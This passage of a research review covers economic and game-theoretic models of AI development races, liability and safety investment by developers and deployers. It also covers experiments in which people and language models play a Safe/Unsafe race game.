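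Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity always reduces the risk and that extra teams usually increase it. They also found, to their surprise, that the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. For the two companies with an enmity of 0.8, the risk rises from 37.5% to 63% if each knows its own capability and to 59% if both know everything. A company that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to skimp on safety to stay ahead.

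OpenAI's charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A modeller who takes this promise at face value would assume that OpenAI feels no enmity towards such a project, but still wouldn't know what enmity to assume towards a particular rival, because OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether that rival qualified.

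### When caution is profitable

In that model, safety only slows a team down, but in practice a company can also make money from it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies' existing incentives to develop AI responsibly may be weaker than is ideal, and that competition may weaken them further.

Suppose three months of testing would cost $40 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm. A company that wants only profit would run the tests if customers, courts and regulators would make it bear $60 million of that harm, but not if they would make it bear only $30 million.

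Competition can reverse the decision even when the company would bear $60 million. If a rival that skips its tests would take $25 million of sales during the delay, testing alone costs a company $65 million in total and leaves it $5 million worse off than if neither tested. If both test, neither loses sales, and each is $20 million better off than if neither tested. A company that skips the tests while its rival runs them is $25 million better off. Each company therefore does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and miss the $20 million gain.

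This is what Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call a collective action problem. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. In the example, companies are more likely to test if they trust each other to do so, if they gain more when both test, if a company that tests alone loses less, if a company that skips alone gains less, or if both suffer more when neither tests. They also say much work remains to find out whether the problem would arise with other kinds or numbers of developers, or with other AI systems.

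A stricter liability law could make the companies in the example test by raising the $60 million to $70 million, even though they would still want only profit. The model's prediction therefore depends on how much of the harm the company has to pay for, which a modeller can at least try to measure.

### Racing and pacing for profit

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for *pacing*, or holding back capability progress so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether two firms that want only profit would ever pace themselves without a government making them.

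In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can occur only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. The *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet, can rise as that firm gets farther above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

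Until then, each firm's profit depends on both capabilities:

profit = e^(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

Here *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing. A firm's payoff is the sum of its future profits, discounted for delay and for the chance that a disaster has already ended them. It excludes any harm to the public.

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. Racing raises a firm's own profit by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, so both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race. The discount rate is 0.25, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard rate is a constant 0.05 a year above the threshold. The value of a steadily growing profit is then:

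value = current profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate + hazard rate)

If both firms race forever, each is worth 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.20 + 0.05), or 10 times its current profit. If both pace along the threshold at half speed, there is no hazard, but profits grow by only 10% a year and each firm is worth 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.10), or 6.67 times its current profit. Both firms would rather race, even though racing carries a 39% chance of disaster within ten years and makes disaster certain eventually.

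Now suppose each firm also counts a disaster as a loss of ten times its profit at the time. With a hazard rate of 0.05, the expected loss in any year is half of that year's profit, so the value of racing falls from 10 to 5. Pacing is still worth 6.67, so both firms now prefer it. This added loss is an illustration and is not in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they do note that if firms counted any social losses, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer conditions under which firms always race.

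Comparing the two values shows which outcome the firms prefer. Whether an outcome is an equilibrium depends instead on what one firm can gain if it alone changes speed. The profit-only model has two cutoffs.

If both firms slow from full speed to half speed, each gives up half of its 20% growth and avoids the hazard, so pacing together is worthwhile when the hazard rate is above 10%. Below 10%, no promise or threat can sustain permanent pacing. At a hazard rate of 5%, for instance, a firm that races is worth at least 10 whatever its rival does, but only 6.67 if both firms pace permanently.

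If a firm with a lead slows down alone, it gives up half of the 30% growth that comes from its own development, while its rival keeps catching up. Slowing alone is worthwhile only when the hazard rate is above 15%, at which point racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

| Hazard rate per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 6.67 | racing only |
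| 12% | 5.88 | 6.67 | racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 6.67 | pacing only |

In general, the cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If the hazard rate rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value.

At 12%, both firms prefer pacing but may still race because each expects the other to. If the firms are tied and only one slows down, it loses profit without reducing the danger, which depends on whichever firm is ahead.

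Pacing also has to start early. If the firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and during the pause their profits stop growing while the hazard continues. With a hazard rate of 12%, a pause of more than about seven months costs each firm more than it gains, so the firms race. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive by shortening the pause and allowing faster growth afterwards. If the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed, pacing would be worth 10 times current profit, as much as racing at a hazard rate of 5%.

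In these models, firms race when the risk is low largely because their payoffs leave out the public's losses. They slow down when the risk is high because the models assume that a disaster ends their profits. An accident that killed many people but left both companies in business would give these firms no reason to slow down.

### Hidden progress and distrust

In the model so far, each firm immediately sees its rival's capabilities. In practice, companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which firms deploy new capabilities after a fixed lag. Until then, the capabilities stay hidden, earn no money and create no risk. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then build a lead before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival responds by racing.

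In the example, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 3.2 years if the hazard rate is 12%, but only up to about eight months if it is 10.5%. The lag makes no difference below 10%, where nothing sustains pacing, or above 15%, where pacing is always an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag by tracking internal progress.

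This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another, so a team can use what it knows only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other's progress, so the prospect of discovery deters them from breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to companies that release new models every few months.

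Even visible progress may not be enough if the firms distrust each other. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop developing more capable technology but cannot restart. Only development creates risk, so once both firms stop, they can keep earning from what they have built without further risk. Each firm wants only profit but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops.

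In a version where both firms would gain by stopping together immediately, the outcome depends on how likely each thinks the other is to be rational. If they think it unlikely, both race until disaster strikes. If they are moderately confident, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. If they are very confident, two rational firms almost never race forever. Faster detection of whether the other firm has stopped can make things worse for a while, because each may prefer to wait for that confirmation before stopping.

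The firms have the same objective in all these cases and differ only in their beliefs. Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both indicated in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Profit-seekers who thought the risk was high enough would say the same, so such statements are weak evidence of whether a developer cares about anything besides profit.

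### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan (2026) tried to quantify the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable.

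A lab's payoff depends on what it has at the end of this period. Each surviving lab has a business of a certain value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys everything for all three. The payoff excludes revenue earned during the period, the benefits of AI to customers, and the losses of everyone outside the labs.

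In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut that research to 0.06% of computing power. The labs would then take 69 months to finish, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The gap comes from how the labs value finishing a month sooner. Under a common rule, it is worth only 0.25%, the monthly discount rate, because all the labs finish together and nobody's odds of winning the prize change. A lab acting alone also gains 2.5% from better odds, for a total of 2.75%. It ignores two thirds of the damage it might cause, since a catastrophe would destroy three businesses and it owns only one. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if this would cut the total hazard over the period by 3 × 2.75, or about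 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under a common rule.

Gan then asked how much of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule comes from the contest for the prize. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab first counts all the damage its own research might cause, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other's effects, so they don't add up in the way Mill thought social causes did.

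These numbers also depend on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the baseline as illustrative. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 44% on average. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, makes the labs settle on spending half of their computing power on capability research.

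A deeper problem is that Gan inferred how much labs want the prize instead of measuring it. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and calculated that they would do so only if they required the hazard to fall by 8.3 points for each month of delay. Discounting and the damage that labs ignore explain 0.75 points of this. Gan attributed the other 7.5 to the contest, but acknowledged that this result depends largely on the choice of one half as the target.

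But other motives could explain the same gap. If the labs race for prestige, or because each believes the world is safer if it leads, the model would still attribute those 7.5 points to a commercial prize. The model implies that labs racing this fast must have a strong reason to be ahead, but it doesn't establish that the reason is money.

The 69-month figure also depends on the payoff because the labs lose very little by waiting in the model, partly because they earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. Revenue during that period could make delay more or less attractive, depending on whether better models or more computing power for customers brought in more money. If the common rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

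### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general and is President Trump's preferred name for it. The companies agreed to four layers of safety controls: internal controls on their models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

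The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to possible future laws but contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

Gan predicts that the audits will not slow the race, because a lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. They might make labs do more safety research, but the labs would offset part of the benefit by racing harder. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

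In Gan's model, a binding rule on every lab's research share would slow the race. Publishing every capability finding immediately would also slow it, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The prediction about the accord follows almost directly from the payoff. Labs that want only a prize and a surviving business have no reason to keep a promise that carries no penalty. If some signatories care about keeping their word, or about being seen to keep it, the accord could affect how they behave. Even then, they have promised only to install controls, so an honest signatory could continue at full speed.

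### More competitors

Most of these models predict that more competitors make a race more dangerous, but for different reasons. In Gan's main version, each new lab adds its own computing power and gives the others another rival to win the prize from. Labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%.

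*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When more firms share the pool, the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

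They also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size, but that firms race even above it. This can happen because a firm can't ensure that nobody builds AGI. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 20. A firm that builds it earns 10 if it works, so its expected payoff is 6 − 8 = −2. If a rival builds it, the firm earns nothing when it works, so its expected payoff is −8. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it would rather build it first than let a rival do so.

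A firm that counts its own losses from a disaster may therefore keep racing. In the racing and pacing example, counting such a loss made both firms prefer to pace, but each would pace only if it expected the other to. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some environments.

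### If developers want something else

Some of these predictions hold for almost any developer that wants to be ahead. Hidden progress makes an agreement harder to keep whether the lead brings money or glory, and a developer that slows down alone achieves little, whatever its reasons. If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

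The prediction that firms always race when the risk is low is much less robust. Two developers who care almost entirely about rank, because they want prestige or simply want to win, gain very little when both advance together. Fudenberg and Koh's model can represent this by keeping *α* at 0.30 and raising *β* from 0.10 to 0.29. The hazard rate above which pacing is possible then falls from 10% to 0.5%, because neither developer loses its rank when both slow down. Racing remains possible up to a hazard rate of 15%, as before. So developers who only want to beat each other may still race, but they would lose less from an agreement to slow down than profit-seekers would.

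This assumes that a disaster would destroy the prestige along with everything else. A founder who would be proud to have built the first AGI even if it later caused a catastrophe has less reason to slow down in response to growing danger.

A developer with a safety mission counts the harm to everybody, but whether it slows down depends on what it believes about its rivals. Suppose the two companies in the first example want only a safe outcome, not money, but each thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival with a working AI would misuse it, with results as bad as a disaster. Each then values a rival's success a fifth as much as its own. Enmity is 0.8, as it was for the companies that stood to earn $100 billion or $20 billion, and the two companies choose the same safety level of 0.625. They run a 37.5% risk of disaster because each fears what the other would do.

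An observer who only watched the race could not tell these companies from profit-seekers, but the two might respond differently to new evidence. If outside audits convinced each company that the chance of misuse was 40%, enmity would fall to 0.4, and both would choose complete safety. The same audits would not affect companies racing for money, because they would still earn $100 billion by winning and $20 billion by losing. The White House Accord's audits could therefore calm a race between developers that distrust each other's intentions, even though they do not slow Gan's profit-seeking labs. But this would work only if rivals saw the results, which the accord does not require the companies to publish.

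## What players do in experimental AI races

Experimenters studying AI races can set the payoffs instead of guessing what developers want, as anyone modelling a real race must. They can then pay volunteers accordingly and compare what the players do with what would earn them the most money. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did this with pairs of strangers online in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asking each volunteer to act as a company competing for "technological supremacy".

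### The rules

In each round, both players choose a Safe or an Unsafe move at the same time. A Safe move takes a player forward one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Each player also earns 1 point if both play Safe and 2 points if both play Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. An Unsafe move therefore raises a player's own earnings by 1.4 points and lowers the rival's by 0.4, whatever the rival does.

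The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so races last nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

Any winner, including a tied one, may then lose everything they earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner at the 90% level who played Unsafe a third of the time has a 30% chance of losing everything. A loser keeps their round points, however many Unsafe moves they made.

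### What money alone recommends

Suppose both players know the race will last nine rounds, and the maximum risk is 90%. Each Unsafe move then adds ten percentage points to a winner's risk. Two players who always play Safe tie and get 50 + 9 = 59 each.

A player who makes one Unsafe move against an always-Safe rival wins by half a step. That player earns 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 points and has a 90% chance of keeping them, so the expected score is about 99.4. Nine Unsafe moves would earn 121.6 points but leave only a 10% chance of keeping them, for an expected score of about 12.2.

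| Own Unsafe moves | Rival makes none | Rival makes one | Rival makes nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 99.4 | 54 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 16.6 |
| 9 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 6.8 |

A player who wants only money does best with one Unsafe move against a rival who makes none, two against a rival who makes one, and eight against a rival who makes nine. With eight, the player finishes half a step behind, keeps 16.6 points and faces no setback, whereas matching the rival's nine means a tie and a 90% chance of losing everything. At the 60% level, matching this rival is worth 27.2 points, which is better than staying behind.

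Real players could not follow this table, because they did not know the length of the race or the rival's future moves. A player who saved a single Unsafe move for the ninth round might find that the race had ended after the fifth. But the calculation shows that someone who wants only money should pay attention to the rival, and respond differently at the 60% and 90% levels to a rival who keeps playing Unsafe.

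### What the players did

Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. From the second round on, they played Unsafe 64% of the time at the 10% level and 56% at both the 60% and 90% levels.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and neither held. They expected less Unsafe play at the 90% level than at the 60% level, but the difference was practically zero. They also expected players' attitudes to risk to predict their moves, and measured these attitudes before the race by having each player choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how they played in the race.

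The first result is hard to explain with a model in which players want only money and calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han also modeled a population in which people tend to copy strategies that earn more. The four strategies are always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after the first round, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players respond strongly to earnings, nearly all moves are Unsafe at the 60% level and almost none are at the 90% level.

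The model fits the real players best when it assumes a much weaker response to differences in points. In that fit, a player who compares their own strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches to it only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

The experimenters added the 10% level later, after seeing that many players opened with an Unsafe move and then responded to their rival. Players chose Unsafe somewhat more often at that level, but the groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the players at the 10% level and 23% at the 60% level, though nationality did not clearly predict players' moves.

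The most interesting findings come from *exploratory* analysis, meaning comparisons that the researchers chose after seeing the data. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 players to estimate what made an Unsafe move more likely:

- **The rival's last move.** If the rival had just played Unsafe, the coefficient was 0.61, which would raise a 50% chance of an Unsafe move to about 65%. This applies to a player who had just played Safe and whose lead or deficit was average.
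- **Falling behind.** After a round in which both played Safe, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.30, so being a step behind would raise a 50% chance to about 57%.
- **The player's first move.** Opening with Unsafe had a coefficient of 0.22, enough to raise a 50% chance in later rounds to about 55%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effect is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. The estimate for the first move falls just short of significance. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate has the opposite sign.

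The evidence for a link with the rival's last move is stronger but still uncertain. In the preregistered analysis, which allows some pairs to be more Unsafe overall than others, the coefficient drops to 0.28 (*p* = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these figures establishes cause and effect, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

### Whether reacting to a rival shows a second motive

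Players may answer an Unsafe move with one of their own because they are angry, because they hate to lose, or just because they want the prize. In the nine-round example, a player who stays Safe after the rival's single Unsafe move gets 8.6 points, while a player who responds with two Unsafe moves gets 89.1.

*Who cooperates in repeated games* supports the simpler explanation for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that players mainly pursue their own earnings. Generous people cooperated more only in the version where selfish players had no reason to cooperate, and most subjects said their own long-term earnings mattered more than helping their partner or doing what was right.

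A second motive would be easier to detect where reacting to a rival lowers a player's earnings. At the 90% level, a player who matches a relentless rival for nine rounds can expect 6.8 points instead of 16.6. That player might want to avoid losing regardless of the points given up, or might just have misjudged the risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not measure the desire to win, but Sheremeta did in a different contest, reported in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* (2016). Two students bid for $8, both paid their bids, and each one's chance of winning was their share of the total bid. Someone who wants only money should never bid more than $2, but 79% of the 184 students did. Sheremeta then offered a prize of $0, and 46.7% still paid to compete.

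Some of these students may have been confused, since those who understood the rules better bid less for the worthless prize. Students who bid more for the worthless prize also bid more for the $8 prize, but this link disappeared once Sheremeta accounted for the other measures, including a test of impulsiveness. So some people probably do pay just to win, but the desire to win may explain little of the overbidding.

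The AI race could include a similar test by removing the 100 points for winning. Winning would then bring only the risk of a setback, so a player who wanted only money would try to finish just behind the winner.

### Language models in the same race

Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for human subjects. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models play against copies of themselves under the same rules. Because a model could return a valid move without understanding the game, they first tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the correct points for a single round. But it correctly identified the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

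Changes that should not matter also affected play. In one test, the researchers gave the players a card listing the immediate points, progress and risk from each move. A player that had already worked these out would gain nothing from the card, yet Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, while average earnings hardly changed. (The margins of error for the two rates overlap.)

In another test, the letters P and Q replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe", and the race was set in several different stories. Qwen's play depended on the story when P meant Safe, but not when Q did. Across the whole test, changing the story shifted the rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points.

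Labels can also change how people play, partly by changing what they expect of each other. Here the model's confusion is enough to explain the result, because it updated the state of the race correctly only 12.5% of the time in a related check. The way the researchers alternated the letters also makes it hard to separate the letters' effect from other differences between runs.

The comparison with people used seven other models, including Claude Opus 5 and several versions of GPT and Gemini. They did not take the comprehension test, and most are much newer than Qwen2.5, so they may not make the same errors. Their average rates of Unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people.

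Instructions had an even larger effect. In some runs, Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, using one of six levels of risk tolerance. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-tolerant raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had made no detectable difference. How a model plays such a race is therefore weak evidence of what it would do under another prompt.

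### Why the number of Unsafe moves does not reveal the objective

The share of Unsafe moves depends on the risk, the rival and the player's beliefs as well as on what the player is trying to achieve. At the 90% level, people and two of the models look almost the same:

| Players | Unsafe moves at 10% | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
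| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |

Gemini 3 Flash responded strongly to the risk level, while people and GPT-5.4-nano did not. People followed their rival's last move much more closely than GPT-5.4-nano did.

A clear pattern of play can fit more than one objective. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the 10% level and almost never at the 90% level. Over nine rounds at the 10% level, two players earn 61.2 points each in expectation if both always play Unsafe and 59 each if both always play Safe. At the 90% level, they earn 6.8 and 59. The pattern therefore fits an agent that maximises the pair's combined points as well as it fits one that maximises its own points and expects its copy to choose as it does.

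The same objective can also produce very different numbers of Unsafe moves. At the 10% level, a player facing an always-Safe rival for nine rounds can expect 109.2 points from one Unsafe move and 109.4 from nine, so a player who wants only money has almost no reason to prefer one over the other. At the 90% level, a player who makes eight Unsafe moves may be deliberately finishing behind a rival who makes nine, even though eight may look reckless.

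A better test would pair people with a rival they know always plays Unsafe, and vary only the maximum risk. In a race that players know will last nine rounds, a player who wants only money should match that rival when the maximum risk is 60% and fall half a step behind when it is 90%, while a player determined not to lose would match the rival in both cases.

### From volunteers to companies

The volunteers received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. The 100-point prize was worth £2, so boredom or the fun of winning could easily outweigh it. A company deciding whether to release a model may have billions of dollars at stake and can pay analysts to work out the risks. Companies don't always calculate well either, as the Texas electricity auctions showed, but they have more reason to learn than someone who plays a single race.

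The setback also differs from the disasters in most race models, which destroy the losers' payoffs as well as the winner's. In the experiment it hurts only the winner, so a player can escape it by losing. The experiment therefore cannot show how much risk people would impose on others, or whether they would slow down to prevent a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which participants explore possible futures for AI in more detail than a two-move game allows. The lessons come from interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, so they are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for measuring what players want.

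The paid race is still useful for testing arguments about companies. It suggests that strangers with no history of conflict may match each other's Unsafe moves, so two developers doing the same would not prove that they are hostile or care only about winning. It also casts doubt on whether a larger penalty will always make competitors more careful, since raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference even though the players bore the whole loss.

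## Incentives of companies that deploy AI models

Many people use AI through a deployer, such as a travel agency whose chatbot runs on a developer's model. Even if both companies want only profit, the agency may spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, and the developer may spend less.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) introduced the bargaining model behind this line of research. In it, a developer and one or more specialist firms agree how to share revenue. The developer then builds a general AI model. Some specialists improve it for their own fields, some sell it unchanged, and some decline to use it.

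### Who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, added accidents and competition between deployers. The accidents are minor ones, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the model leaves out catastrophes. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer negotiates a fee for using the model.
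3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers choose how much to sell.

Deployers pay for accidents through fines and damaged reputations. The developer pays for none of them, but it can charge more for a safer model. The part of the accident cost that training can reduce is:

avoidable cost per sale = *b* ÷ (deployer's training + developer's training^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *b* is the size of the avoidable cost and *β* is how quickly training reduces it. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the developer's general training suits each deployer's product less well.

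Each deployer has a target level of safety and adds only enough to reach it. If the target is 100 and the developer's training improves from 40 to 50, the deployer reduces its own contribution from 60 to 50, and the product is no safer. The developer's training makes products safer only once it exceeds the target by itself, and deployers then add nothing.

### Why deployers spend more than the industry would choose

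A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win customers from its rivals. Suppose there are five deployers whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical. Tsoy's formulas then imply that when one deployer gains $7 from safer products, its four rivals lose $1 each, so the industry gains only $3.

If the training costs $6, each deployer does it, because it gains a net $1 whatever the others do. But when all five do it, each gains $7, loses $4 to its rivals and pays $6, so it ends up $3 worse off. The deployers are in a prisoner's dilemma, as developers often are in race models, except that here competition leads to more safety.

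Even if companies train their models more than is best for the industry's profit, the public may still benefit from more training, because industry profit leaves out harm to customers that companies don't pay for. Competition can also reduce safety, because with more deployers in the market, each sells less and so gains less from training.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, find a similar problem with the quality of AI products in general. In their model, policies that push prices down can weaken deployers' incentive to improve their products, while making deployers compete on quality always benefits consumers.

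### Why the developer may spend too little

Suppose a developer wants only profit, and a round of safety training would cost it 10 and save five deployers 3 each on training of their own. The deployers would save 15 in total, so the companies as a group would gain 5. If the developer can capture 60% of those savings through its fees, it gets 9 and declines to do the training. With the same objective, it does the training if it can capture 70%, because it then gets 10.5.

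In Tsoy's model, the type of fee alone can make this difference. With the same five deployers, a developer with enough bargaining power to claim 70% of the value receives the full 70% if it charges a flat subscription. If it charges by the amount of text the model processes, every sale costs the deployer more, and the deployer loses business. Each dollar the developer receives then costs the deployer about $1.17, so the developer ends up with 60%.

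Everyone would gain if the deployers paid the developer 2 in advance to do the training. But each deployer negotiates its own fee after the developer has made its decision, and none pays for the benefit to the others.

When deployers do the safety training themselves, the developer's refusal to do it wastes money but does not make products less safe. If only the developer could do the training, its refusal would make products less safe. Competition among deployers can also push the developer to do more safety training, because deployers will pay extra for safety that helps them take one another's customers.

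### Changing who is liable

Now suppose that only the developer can do the training, and that the 15 is the amount deployers would save in accident costs. The developer captures 60% of that and declines to train. A new law then makes the developer liable for a third of the accident costs. Training now appears to save the developer 5 directly and earn it 60% of the remaining 10, for a total of 11, so it should go ahead.

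But the developer will also raise its fee to cover the claims it expects. Training would cut that surcharge by 5, so the two sides bargain over that saving too. The developer again gets 60% of 15, or 9, and declines. Tsoy concludes that dividing existing liability differently changes the fees but not the investment or anyone's profit.

New liability can change the decision. Suppose the law also makes companies pay for harm that victims now bear, and training would reduce that harm by 2. The value at stake rises to 17 and the developer captures 10.2, so it does the training. But if training can't prevent most of the newly covered accidents, the law mainly makes the business less profitable, and companies may spend less on safety.

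The result about dividing liability depends on deployers knowing how safe a model is when they negotiate. If they can't tell, a safer model earns no higher fee, and the developer has no reason to spend the 10. Making the developer liable for the full 15 would give it a reason, because its fee would stay the same and it would keep the whole saving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the legal economist Steven Shavell, similarly warns that companies with no exposure to liability will invest too little in prevention.

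Several new laws extend liability to developers. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) explains that the directive covers software developers whose component made a product defective. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that companies cannot use contracts to limit what they owe injured people, but a developer may still be able to charge deployers for the risk. A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). On Tsoy's account, such laws will affect safety mainly where they make companies pay for harm that victims used to bear.

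*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a physician who uses an AI tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients and who is liable if relying on it leads to the wrong treatment. As liability rises, the physician may switch from overusing the tool to underusing it, then back to overusing it, depending on how the AI firm changes the tool's design in response.

### What safety rules do

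Tsoy compares four kinds of intervention, assuming perfect enforcement:

| Intervention | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety for finished products | rises if the minimum is above the deployers' target | deployers may stop using AI |
| Minimum training by the developer | rises only if the minimum is above the deployers' target | the developer may leave the market |
| Larger fines for accidents | rises | lower profits |
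| Subsidies for safety training | rises if paid to deployers that do their own training, or to the developer if they do none | public cost |

A moderate minimum for the developer can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make products safer. In the example where the deployers would otherwise do the training, it leaves the developer 1 worse off but the companies as a group 5 better off.

None of these rules reduces safety in Tsoy's model. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak rule that applies only to deployers can reduce it. In a version of the paper's example, each point of safety brings in $1, which a developer and a deployer split equally. Adding *x* points costs *x*²/100 dollars. Without regulation, each company adds 25 points and earns $25 − $6.25 = $18.75.

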